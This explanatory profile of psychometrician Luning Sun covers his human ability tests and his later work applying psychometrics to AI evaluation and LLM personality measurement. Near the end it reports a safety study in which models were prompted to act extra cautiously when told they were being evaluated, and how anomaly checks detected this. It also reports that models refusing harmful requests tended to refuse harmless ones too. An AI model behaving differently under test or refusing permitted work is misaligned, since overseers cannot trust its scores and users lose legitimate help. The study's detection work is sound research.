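# Luning Sun: from psychological testing to the evaluation of AI systems

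## Who is Luning Sun, and how did Sun learn to measure people?

Luning Sun is a psychometrician at the University of Cambridge. Psychometrics is the science of building psychological tests and checking that they measure what they should. Sun spent more than a decade working on tests for people, mostly tests of reasoning. Since 2023 he has also co-written studies that apply psychometric methods to artificial intelligence, mainly to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

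Developers usually report what an AI system can do as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share of tasks the system got right. This gives little ground for predicting how the system will handle other tasks, which is what a hospital or an employer wants to know before relying on it. People who test schoolchildren, job applicants and patients face the same difficulty, and psychometrics offers ways of dealing with it. Luning Sun's staff page at Cambridge Judge Business School lists a study that draws up "ability profiles" of AI models to predict their results on unfamiliar tasks, and work on better benchmarks for medical AI.

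### Education and posts

Sun comes from Qingdao, China, and entered Zhejiang University in Hangzhou without a subject in mind. In an interview for Gates Cambridge's *Memory and the ageing population* (2011), he said he chose psychology because of an introductory course whose professor ran experiments in class. One of his student projects compared Chinese students learning German with German students learning Chinese. The Chinese students were more often mentally burnt out, while the Germans were more often physically exhausted. Sun received his BSc in psychology in 2008, then took a master's in neurocognitive psychology, the study of mental processes together with the brain, at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. He finished it in 2010 with a project on how people learn from context when they search a visual scene.

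Sun first worked on tests in 2007, when he was an undergraduate intern at a psychiatric hospital in Munich, according to the Psychometrics Centre's staff profile, *Dr Luning Sun*. He joined a project on whether software could produce valid written interpretations of patients' answers to the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire that clinicians use in diagnosis. In 2008 he carried out a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, on the norms of neuropsychological tests. Norms are the scores of a reference group, which clinicians need to tell whether a patient's score is low. In 2009 he worked on a brain-imaging study of how patients with schizophrenia work out what other people are thinking.

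Sun found the Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge by searching for psychometrics online, emailed it and got an instant reply. He began a PhD there in 2010 on a Gates Cambridge scholarship, which pays the full costs of postgraduates from outside the UK. At the time of the 2011 interview, he planned to build a memory test for people with neurological disorders, one that might also detect early Alzheimer's disease. The subject later changed, and the Psychometrics Centre's *Gates Cambridge Scholarship Programme* describes his doctoral research as using adaptive testing, in which each answer determines the next question, to measure how well people recognise emotions from facial expressions. He completed the PhD in 2014.

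Sun has stayed at the Centre since, under two titles. The Psychometrics Centre's staff list gives his title as Research Director, alongside David Stillwell as Academic Director. The business school, which has housed the Centre since 2016, lists him as a Research Associate. The Centre's profile of him gives both titles, but it places the research post in the school's operations and technology group, while the school places it in organisational behaviour.

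### What a test has to do

A talk Sun gave in October 2014, close in subject to the doctorate, illustrates the basic ideas of psychometrics. Sun (2014), in *Using the Ekman 60 Faces Test to Detect Emotion Recognition Deficit*, examined a widely used test in which a person looks at faces and labels each as happy, sad, surprised, afraid, disgusted or angry. Brain injuries often impair this skill. Sun had answers from 194 brain injury patients, a large number for clinical research, and from a comparison group without injuries.

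Each face in the test is an item, a single question or task. The skill behind the answers is a construct, an ability or trait that cannot be observed directly, so the tester infers it from related behaviours. To work out the structure of this construct, Sun compared several statistical models of the answers. The model that fit best had a general ability to recognise emotion plus six narrower abilities, one for each emotion. He also recommended scores that take into account how hard each face is. A plain count of correct answers gives the same credit for an obvious smile as for an expression that most people misread.

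Reliability is how consistently a test measures. John Rust, a professor at the Centre who taught on the same course as Sun, explains the classical theory in Rust (2018), *Classical Test Theory and Practice*. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and reliability runs from 0, where the score is all error, to 1, where there is no error. Rust expects a reliability of about 0.92 from an ability test given to one person at a time, 0.75 from a personality scale and only 0.50 from a test of creativity.

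Validity is how far a test measures the construct it claims to measure. A reliable test may still lack it. If the six labels in the faces test were rare words, people's scores would be consistent but would largely reflect vocabulary. Sun also checked whether a given score meant the same thing in a patient as in a healthy person, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. He found some faces that were unfairly hard or easy for one group. When he let the statistical model treat those faces differently in the two groups, the remaining faces were enough to compare patients with controls on the separate emotions. Measurement invariance is much harder to establish when one of the groups is not human.

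The analysis relied on item response theory, a family of statistical models that calculate the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties, such as difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, call it one of the most popular kinds of statistical model in psychometrics. Because it places people and questions on the same scale, two people can answer different questions and still receive comparable scores, provided the tester knows how hard each question is.

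Adaptive testing depends on this. Sun's lecture slides, *Psychometrics Module, Lecture 3*, illustrate it with an arithmetic test taken by Kumamon, a cartoon bear. In a standard test, the bear would get every question, from 2 + 2 upwards, and most would be wasted. The adaptive version starts with 8 × 4, moves up to 182 + 427 and then 1134 × 16, drops back to 1712 + 3218 and ends with 204 × 16, closing in on the level at which the bear starts to fail. After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of the bear's ability and picks the unused question that gives the most information about someone at that level.

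The test can stop once the estimate is precise enough. Sun's slides relate this precision to reliability with the formula reliability = 1 − SE², where SE is the standard error, the typical error in the ability estimate, on a scale where people's abilities have a standard deviation of 1. A standard error of 0.32 corresponds to a reliability of 0.90, and a standard error of 0.55 corresponds to a reliability of 0.70. To shorten the faces test, Sun tried a fixed form with 24 faces, four per emotion, and a simulated adaptive version. The simulation suggested that the adaptive version could cut testing time significantly with about the same precision as the full test.

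### A public bank of ability tests

An adaptive test needs a large stock of items whose difficulty is already known. Building that stock is expensive, because specialists have to write each item and then try it out on hundreds of people. The International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR) is an attempt to build one as a public good. The Psychometrics Centre won a three-year grant for it in 2014, with partners at the University of Münster in Germany and Northwestern University in the United States. The Centre's *The International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR)* describes a public-domain, open-source bank of tests that would "build heavily on automatic item generation techniques", meaning that computers would write many of the items.

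Sun's first job after his doctorate was as a research associate on ICAR, he says in Gates Cambridge's *Luning Sun*. The Centre's profile lists him as the project's director. ICAR's 16-item short test covers four kinds of task: completing visual patterns, mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, continuing series of letters and numbers, and verbal reasoning. In his lecture slides, Sun also refers students to adaptive tests on an ICAR site, including one of emotion recognition, the subject of his PhD.

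In June 2026 the team deposited its tests, data and item generators in a research archive as Doebler, Revelle and colleagues (2026), *Items, psychometrica data and automatic item generators*. Sun was one of the eleven members of the core team. The deposit is open for scientific use only, because the team judged that a fully public licence would be less likely to protect the scoring keys. This is a standing problem for free tests, since test-takers can also read any item bank that is open to every researcher. A program that writes new items on demand can help avoid this problem.

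### Writing test items by computer

Automatic item generation means using a computer to write test items from rules chosen to make the items' difficulty predictable. The simpler method takes a proven question and swaps its surface details, such as names and numbers. This takes little effort, but the copies do not always work the way the original does, and people who practise enough learn the template. A more ambitious method starts from a theory of what makes a question hard. The designer lists the features that make a question demanding, combines them systematically and estimates how much difficulty each one adds. A new question then has a predicted difficulty before anyone has tried it, which later made the technique attractive for testing AI systems.

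In *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, Sun, Liu and Luo (2019) applied the second method to a familiar kind of puzzle, in which the test-taker sees five numbers and continues the series. Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University, who later worked with Sun on AI, designed the experiments and supervised the project. Yanan Liu gathered the data, and Sun analysed them and wrote the paper. They wanted harder questions because existing series were too easy for many Chinese students. The best students all scored near the top, so the test could not distinguish between them.

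The generator works with three features:

- The numbers may be integers, fractions or square roots.
- The rule may add a constant, multiply by a constant, add the two preceding numbers or multiply the two preceding numbers.
- The rule may apply to the numbers themselves (one step) or to the increments or ratios between them (two steps).

The permitted combinations give 18 item models, or templates: ten with one step and eight with two. In the series 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, for example, the numbers follow none of the four rules directly, but the increments of 1, 2, 4 and 8 double each time. The next increment is therefore 16, and the answer is 33. The solver has to derive a second series, hold it in memory, find its rule and use the result to extend the first.

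To keep arithmetic from interfering with the test, Sun and colleagues capped the starting numbers, increments and ratios at 5 and accepted unworked expressions such as 3 × 3 × 3 as answers. The program produced six series for each one-step model and four for each two-step model, 92 in total. The researchers divided these into four overlapping sets and gave them on paper to 466 students in classrooms. The 211 students from a vocational high school and an evening college received only one-step series, while the 255 university students received both kinds. The researchers used the items shared between sets to place all the results on one scale. The comparison between one-step and two-step series depends on this linking, because the weaker group received no two-step series.

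### Predicting difficulty

To turn features into predictions, Sun and colleagues used the linear logistic test model. It gives the chance that a person solves an item as

P = exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b))

where a is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The same formula with a separately estimated b for every item is the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory. What the linear logistic version adds is the assumption that b is a sum: each feature has its own difficulty, and an item's difficulty is the total for the features it contains, up to a constant that fixes the zero of the scale.

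As an invented example, suppose a student has ability a = 1 and a one-step series has difficulty b = −1. Then a − b is 2, and the chance of success is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If a second arithmetic step adds 1.5 to the difficulty, b rises to 0.5, a − b falls to 0.5, and the chance of success falls to 62%. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is exactly 50%.

In the real estimates, the easiest case, a series of integers that rise by a constant, has a difficulty of 0. A rule of multiplying by a constant adds 0.98, and having to work out the increments first adds 3.81. The series 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 involves both, so its predicted difficulty is 4.79. Fractions add 3.15, with a correction that depends on the rule, because adding fractions requires a common denominator and multiplying them does not. This makes addition rules harder than multiplication rules for fractions, the reverse of the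 order for integers. The table compares some of these sums with the average difficulty that the Rasch model estimated for the same template from the students' answers.

| Example series | Rule | Sum of feature difficulties | Difficulty from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | add a constant | 0 | −3.46 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 | multiply by a constant | 0.98 | −2.12 |
| 1/2, 1, 3/2, 2, 5/2 | add a constant, with fractions | 3.15 | 0.11 |
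| 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 | increments double | 4.79 | 0.04 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | each increment is the product of the two before it | 5.93 | 2.48 |
| 1, 2, 4, 16, 128 | each ratio is the product of the two before it | 6.38 | 2.69 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only their orderings can be compared, and these mostly agree. Across individual items, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.88, which means the features explained 77% of the variance in difficulty (0.88 squared). This is a strong result for a handful of rules, but Sun and colleagues estimated the feature difficulties from the same answers that supplied the Rasch difficulties, and they chose the corrections for fractions after seeing those data. They did not run the stricter test of generating new series and checking the predictions against new students.

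The series worked well as a measuring instrument. Two indices of its reliability were 0.98 and 0.87. As a check on validity, the students also solved five puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning with figures, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70 after correction for measurement error. The correction is large because five puzzles make an imprecise test, with a reliability of 0.61. The uncorrected correlation was probably nearer 0.5.

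The researchers dropped seven items, six of them because more than 95% of students got them right. The seventh was the series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19. The program had built it as a two-step problem in which each increment (3, 2, 5, 7) is the sum of the two before it, but the numbers themselves follow the same rule, so a student could solve it in one step. One of the paper's own examples, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, has a similar flaw. The intended answer is 19, but these are also the first five prime numbers, and a student who noticed would answer 13 with good reason. A generator can follow its rules perfectly and still produce a question that measures something else, so a person has to check the output.

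Sun and colleagues acknowledged that items from the same template also differed in difficulty for reasons the features did not capture. They wanted a larger and more varied sample before anyone used the generator in high-stakes examinations. Nearly four in five of their students were women.

A related project had met the same limit a year earlier. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) started from mental operations, such as noticing that two series alternate or that numbers come in clusters, instead of kinds of number. They defined five operations, built 13 item models from them and tested 11 on 570 people online. The operations explained 69% of the variance in difficulty, and scores on the two forms of the test correlated at 0.60 and 0.66 with the ICAR short test. For one item, the model predicted a middling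 difficulty of −0.59, but the estimate from people's answers was 3.80, nearly the highest in the test. The item alternated a series that tripled with one that doubled, while both series doubled in related items, and none of the five operations accounted for that difference. Loe and colleagues released the generator as a free package for the statistical language R.

Sun's work on human tests went beyond number series. The Psychometrics Centre's publication list includes a 2020 study with Luo and several ICAR colleagues on generating verbal logic questions in more than one language. It also includes a 2022 paper on the Unmind Index, a digital assessment of mental health and well-being at work.

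## How did Sun come to study AI, and what does Sun argue about testing it?

Sun's first papers on AI appeared in 2023 as preprints, which are posted online before journal review. In July he co-wrote a study with Google DeepMind researchers on whether personality tests work on language models. In October he and six colleagues made a general case for testing AI with the methods of his own field, psychological testing, in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Sun does not appear to have explained the change of subject in a talk or interview, so the only public evidence of how it happened is the order of the papers and the names of his co-authors.

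### The collaborators

Fang Luo and Xing Xie started the October project. Luo, the Beijing Normal University psychologist, had already worked with Sun on number series. Xie is a computer scientist and senior research manager at Microsoft Research. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2023), Xie traced the paper to a workshop in February 2023 and to months of discussion with psychometricians. Xie said that developers used to build a system for one job, such as translation, and could test it on that job, but that language models now perform tasks nobody trained them for.

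Xiting Wang, then also at Microsoft, and Liming Jiang, from Luo's university, wrote the early drafts. Jiang and Luo had already studied AI as a tool for testing people. In *A new type of mental health assessment using artificial intelligence technique*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2022) called for more psychological expertise in such tools and stricter checks of their reliability and validity. David Stillwell, Sun's colleague at the Psychometrics Centre, brought experience in predicting people's psychological traits from social media data.

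José Hernández-Orallo brought long experience in measuring machine intelligence. He is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València and a research fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with degrees in computer science and a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science. His 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* treats the evaluation of natural and artificial intelligence as one subject. He was also connected to Sun's earlier work through Bao Sheng Loe, who led the 2018 number series study. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues proposed a measure of how general an intelligence is, for animals, people and machines. In November 2023 Hernández-Orallo spoke about AI evaluation at the Psychometrics Centre. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Psychometrics Centre Seminars* page, which gives Sun as a contact, lists no other talks in the series between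 May 2019 and that one.

Sun, Luo and Xie jointly supervised the October paper and are its corresponding authors. The argument is the whole group's, and the paper doesn't distinguish Sun's opinions from the others'. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main international society for computing, published the article in May 2026.

### Why benchmark totals are not enough

Testing on specific tasks suits a system with one job. Wang and colleagues accept that testers should judge a program meant to drive a car safely by its driving, as they do with people. But a general-purpose system has no fixed list of tasks, because its users keep inventing new ones. For example, ChatGPT can write a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play, which testers would be unlikely to think of checking.

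Adding more tasks does not solve the problem. BIG-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 tasks, includes some on biology and medicine, but these cover few of the situations a medical assistant could meet. In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated that a thorough medical test covering 20 diseases (up to three at once), five age groups and ten levels of difficulty would need 67,500 combinations.

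Wang and colleagues instead propose testing for constructs, an approach they call construct-oriented evaluation. Spatial reasoning, for example, helps with navigating a new place, recognising a rotated shape and drawing plans for an engine. A good measure of it should help predict performance on all three tasks, and on tasks nobody has thought of yet. It should also help explain failures, since a system that does badly at both navigation and engine plans may do so because of a single weakness.

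This works only if a fairly small number of constructs underlies the many things a system does. Wang and colleagues take this assumption from behavioural science and quote the psychometrician Louis Thurstone, who wrote that "to deny this faith is to affirm the primary chaos of nature". A lot of evidence supports the assumption for people. Cognitive ability helps predict school grades, and personality measures help predict health, job satisfaction and criminal activity.

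The evidence for AI was much thinner in 2023. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a study by Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and others, who compared 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together. Three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for 82% of the variation between models. So a model that does well on one task in a group tends to do well on the others. But the argument requires the factors to predict results on tasks outside the 27, and this finding does not show that they do.

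Wang and colleagues went well beyond this evidence when they wrote that "we can confidently predict" a system's performance as a medical assistant if it has excellent scores on the right constructs. They extended the claim to kinds of medical practice that do not yet exist. Sun's later work on ability profiles tested prediction directly.

### From a construct to a test

Wang and colleagues divide the work into three stages. In the first, testers identify the constructs, either from theory or from data. A panel of experts working from theory might notice that language models often make things up, compare this with confabulation in neurological patients, and agree on a definition that fits machines. The Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions anonymously, keeps the most senior person from deciding the outcome. Researchers working from data collect many scores and run a factor analysis,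 as psychologists did to identify the Big Five personality traits.

A psychological construct defined for people may need a new definition when applied to AI. Human emotional intelligence, for example, includes awareness of one's own emotions. Wang and colleagues would drop that part for an AI system and keep the ability to recognise, understand and respond to other people's emotions.

In the second stage, testers write items that depend on the construct and on as little else as possible. They can use abstract puzzles such as number series, which leave out distracting detail, or simulations of real situations, which are closer to actual use but bring in more unwanted influences. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring the answers with item response theory, which lets testers compare test-takers who answered different questions. This matters more for AI than for people because test questions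 end up in training data, so testers must keep replacing them and still be able to compare this year's system with last year's.

Finally, testers check whether the test is reliable and valid. To see whether scores are consistent, they can give the test to the same system twice or compare two equivalent versions. For validity, a measure of critical thinking should correlate with skill at argument and much less with spatial reasoning. Scores should also predict something outside the test. For instance, a chatbot that scores higher on emotional understanding should get better reviews from its users. Most benchmarks are never checked this way, and a test that failed this last check would be of little use to a hospital, even if its scores were consistent.

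### Dr. A.I. applies for a job

Sun applied the argument to medicine in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. He wrote the first draft, and Luo was the corresponding author. Their co-authors were the rest of the 2023 group and Christopher Gibbons of the health software company Oracle Health, who had earlier worked on questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health.

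The article opens with a medical practice hiring a junior doctor. One candidate, Dr. Alex Ivy, or Dr. A.I. for short, has excellent results on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Sun and colleagues ask how the practice should decide whether this candidate is ready to start. Medical regulators do not rely on a written exam alone even for humans. In the United Kingdom, medical students must pass both a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a practical assessment, in which they respond to situations from medical work.

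A high total score can also hide dangerous errors. GPT-4 passed the Japanese national medical licensing examination, but language models taking it sometimes chose options a doctor must never choose. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) gives the example of euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan. The school adds that a good exam result predicts a human doctor's work fairly well, but an AI system with the same score can make mistakes no such doctor would make.

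Empathy is the article's main example of a construct that a written exam misses. Sun and colleagues suggest having the system talk with an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. A joke might be acceptable for cheering up a friend, but it would be wrong here, and human raters would mark it down. Google had already used patient actors and specialist doctors to rate AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, on communication skills. Raters disagree, so Sun and colleagues want testers to report how closely the ratings match.

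A conversation of this kind has no answer key, which makes it harder for training to spoil the test. Sun and colleagues are concerned about data contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training data and the model scores well partly because it has seen them. For ordinary benchmark questions, they propose automatic item generation, the technique from Sun's number series work, which could replace leaked questions with new ones of predictable difficulty.

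The article does not discuss whether difficulty estimates based on human answers hold for AI systems. Sun's estimates for number series came from the answers of Chinese students, for whom a second arithmetic step heavily strained memory. The same step may be easy for a language model, which may instead fail on something the students hardly noticed. Testers would need to estimate the difficulties again from the answers of AI systems, and perhaps again for each new generation of them.

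### Human review of borderline cases

The article's boldest proposal concerns how health professionals should supervise an AI system. At first, they would check everything it produces. Later, testers would use the constructs they had measured in the system to predict how well it will do on each case. Staff would reject the output if the system is predicted to fail and accept it if the system is predicted to clearly succeed. "Only in borderline cases is human oversight necessary", Sun and colleagues write. They add that decisions should take the stakes into account, but they give no thresholds and report no trial of the scheme.

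The weak point is that nobody checks the accepted cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles 10,000 cases and the prediction for each of 8,000 accepted ones is a 99% chance of success. If that figure is right, about 80 errors go unseen, but if the true rate is 95%, about 400 do. The hospital would also be slow to find out, because its staff look only at the borderline cases. It could check a random sample of accepted cases, but then staff would no longer review only borderline ones.

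High exam scores may make people overconfident in medical AI. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from a machine-learning centre in Munich, reports that even the best medical models, despite high exam scores, frequently fail when researchers stress-test them in realistic scenarios. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that optimism based on medical exams is already leading people to try these systems on real patients. Sun and colleagues want better predictors than exam scores, but a hospital would have to show that the new predictions are accurate for its own patients.

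Costly errors cause trouble even when the predictions are accurate. A $20 review that catches the error is worth doing whenever the chance of an error times its cost exceeds $20. That means a chance above 10% for a clumsy letter that costs $200 to fix, and above 1 in 10,000 for a missed diagnosis that costs $200,000. To establish an error rate that low with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 similar cases in a row without an error. Until then, nearly every serious case would count as borderline. The scheme looks much less workable for diagnosis than for routine paperwork.

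### Do human constructs fit machines?

The main objection to this approach is that psychologists developed their constructs and tests for people. Wang and colleagues raised it themselves in 2023. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire hardly affects a person's answers, but it can change a language model's answers substantially. Fast thinking often goes with high ability in people, but smaller language models are usually faster than larger ones, and nobody concludes that they are more intelligent. The group therefore said it expected AI to need new tests as well as adapted ones. Sun and colleagues repeated the warning in the medical article.

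Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. In their view, treating a model's test score as a measure of the human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is there to measure.

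Their technical point is about measurement invariance, which Sun had checked between patients and healthy people in his work on the faces test. Without it, a person and a language model can get the same score for different reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest a related check, differential item functioning, which finds items that are harder for one group than for another of the same ability.

Both groups want tests designed for AI, so they disagree less than the titles suggest. But Sühr and colleagues also argue that, with either kind of test, scores on many benchmarks may rise together simply because larger models with more training data do better at everything. In that case, a factor called "reasoning" might largely reflect the computing power used in training. Researchers would have to show that the factor predicts something that model size and training data do not.

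Psychometrics also needs a population, because a test score gets its meaning from what the test's designers know about how a defined group of people answers. Xie called the lack of such a group for AI a notable challenge, and the problem is still open. Thousands of public models descend from a few originals, so they are too closely related to count as separate individuals. A single model can also play many characters, depending on the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at how much a model's answers vary. A little variation would suggest one person answering repeatedly, and a lot would suggest a population. They admit that they do not know how much variation would indicate a population.

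John Rust, who led the Psychometrics Centre until he retired in 2019, has doubts about the foundations of such testing. Rust (2026) writes in *When Intelligence Left the Test* that classical tests assume that an ability already exists and that the test samples it, whereas an AI system adapts during a conversation. This is a serious problem for an empathy test with an actor, where each reply depends on the previous ones, but it matters less for separate questions that are each asked in a new conversation.

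### Adaptive tests and the safety benchmarks

Zhuang and colleagues are more optimistic about applying methods from human testing to AI. Their paper's subtitle is "AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans", and they mainly want to adopt adaptive testing. They accept that machines and people find different things hard. Language models have had trouble telling whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, for example. They therefore propose estimating the difficulty of each item from the responses of AI systems. This addresses part of the objection about human tests, but it doesn't settle which construct the items measure.

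The test can be shorter because it leaves out items that give little information about the system being tested. A common model extends the Rasch formula by multiplying a − b, the gap between ability and difficulty, by the item's discrimination d, which measures how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The information an item gives is d² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. With d = 1, an item that the system has a 50% chance of getting right gives 0.25 units of information, and one with a 95% chance gives less than 0.05. Zhuang and colleagues cite a study in which 50 well-chosen items, out of nearly 1,000, ranked AI systems in almost the same order as the full benchmark.

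Item statistics can also expose bad questions. If stronger systems fail an item more often than weaker ones, the answer key may be wrong. Zhuang and colleagues believe this works because AI systems have similar designs and overlapping training data. They leave open whether AI will eventually need a separate "Machine Psychometrics". Wang and colleagues put more weight on deciding what a benchmark should measure before shortening it. Two of Zhuang's co-authors, Patrick Kyllonen and Jiyun Zu, also worked with Sun on the ability-profile study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

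A larger trial of these tools came in August 2026 from researchers outside Sun's group. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. One of them, Konstantinos Voudouris, has also written papers with Hernández-Orallo.

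The benchmarks measured several qualities rather than a single one called safety. In the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and scores on the benchmarks concerned had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. This would not be visible in a total score, as Wang and colleagues had argued about benchmarks in general.

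The three factors need more checking because they may partly reflect how the answers were graded. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used language models as graders, the two in the truthfulness group used other trained scoring programs, and the two in the contextual harm group searched the answers for set phrases. Do-Not-Answer was designed to test refusals but ended up in the truthfulness group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the factor names summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs, and that it is unclear from the data whether there are two factors or three.

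On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. This advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

The study also used a method for detecting cheating in human exams, which looks for unlikely patterns such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. To imitate a system that behaves better under test than in use, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should act with maximum caution. When the models were cautious on only some questions, the method caught at least 80% of the runs, but it also flagged 10% of honest models. When they were cautious throughout, it caught only 35%, but adding a comparison with each model's earlier scores raised detection to at least 94%. A model trained to evade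 such checks might be harder to catch. The researchers also note that a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts safe behaviour in use.

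## Can a personality test measure a language model?

The gap between test scores and behaviour in use is also the main difficulty in Sun's first AI study, which gave personality questionnaires to language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) examined whether such questionnaires are reliable and valid for a machine, and whether a prompt can change the personality they measure. It was not Sun's own project. Sun is fourth of nine authors, and five of the nine, including both first authors, list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as "A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models", and Cambridge Judge Business School announced it on 19 December in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025).

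The questionnaires measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. These are extraversion (being outgoing and energetic), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (being responsible and hardworking), neuroticism (being prone to anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience (being curious and creative).

### One model, 1,250 respondents

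The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Their main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and their second was the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). They added 11 short scales from four other questionnaires, covering mood, aggression, values and creativity, which are related to personality in people. For each item, the model rated a statement such as "I am the life of the party", usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded the rating to which the model gave the highest probability. They presented every item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

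One set of scores per model would not have been enough to calculate a correlation, which measures whether two scores rise and fall together. If a model scored 3.8 for extraversion on one questionnaire and 3.9 on the other, the scores would be close, but a single pair could not show whether they vary together. Studies of people get the variation they need by testing many people, but a model gives much the same answers each time it receives the same prompt.

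So the researchers varied the prompt. Each prompt told the model to "respond in a way that matches this description" and gave one of 50 short biographies. In one, the speaker loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The researchers also used five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the rating scale, which made 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents. Each answered 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Because the same simulated respondents answered every questionnaire, the researchers could correlate scores across questionnaires.

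### Three kinds of validity

The study checked three kinds of validity:

- **Convergent validity** means that two tests of the same trait agree. Extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should have a high correlation with extraversion on the BFI.
- **Discriminant validity** means that tests of different traits agree much less. Extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should have a weaker correlation with agreeableness on the BFI. The researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation.
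- **Criterion validity** means that a score is related to other things as theory predicts. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, so agreeableness scores should fall as scores on an aggression scale rise.

The results depended mostly on how developers had trained the model. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. The table compares a base version of PaLM with instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, and with GPT-4o. The number in a PaLM model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Cronbach's alpha measures a scale's reliability by how consistent its answers are with one another, and the researchers required at least 0.70.

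| Model | Cronbach's alpha, lowest to highest trait | Average convergent correlation | Average gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The base model's answers were close to useless. It had the same number of parameters as Flan-PaLM 62B, so its size was not the reason. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better. Even for GPT-4o, a convergent correlation of 0.90 and a gap of 0.48 imply that scores on supposedly different traits had an average absolute correlation of about 0.42, whereas in people the five traits are only weakly related.

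Criterion validity followed a similar pattern. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity, in line with research on people. But these criteria were also measured with questionnaires, which nobody had validated for language models. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised the problem and looked for evidence in a different kind of task.

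### Setting a personality with adjectives

To do this, they first had to change the models' personalities. They took a list of adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, and extended it to 104. They then added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. With five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies, each model received 2,250 different descriptions.

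In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied more, with the typical score moving by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest levels in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in the small Mistral 7B Instruct. Prompts that set all five traits at once controlled the scores less well, but in the two best models the score for each trait still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

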